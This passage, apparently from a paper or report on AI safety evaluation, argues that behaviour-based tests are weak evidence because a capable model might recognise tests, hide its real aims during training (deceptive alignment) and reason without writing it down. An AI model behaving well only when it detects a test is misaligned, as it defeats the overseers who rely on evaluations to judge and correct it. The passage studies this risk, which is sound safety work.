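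A more serious problem is that a capable model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims during training. Testing more often does little to solve this, since a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next. OpenAI expects models to become more aware of tests as perplexity falls, and Kaplan notes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Passing tests at twenty checkpoints is therefore much weaker evidence than passing twenty independent tests would be, and the finished model still needs its own full evaluation.
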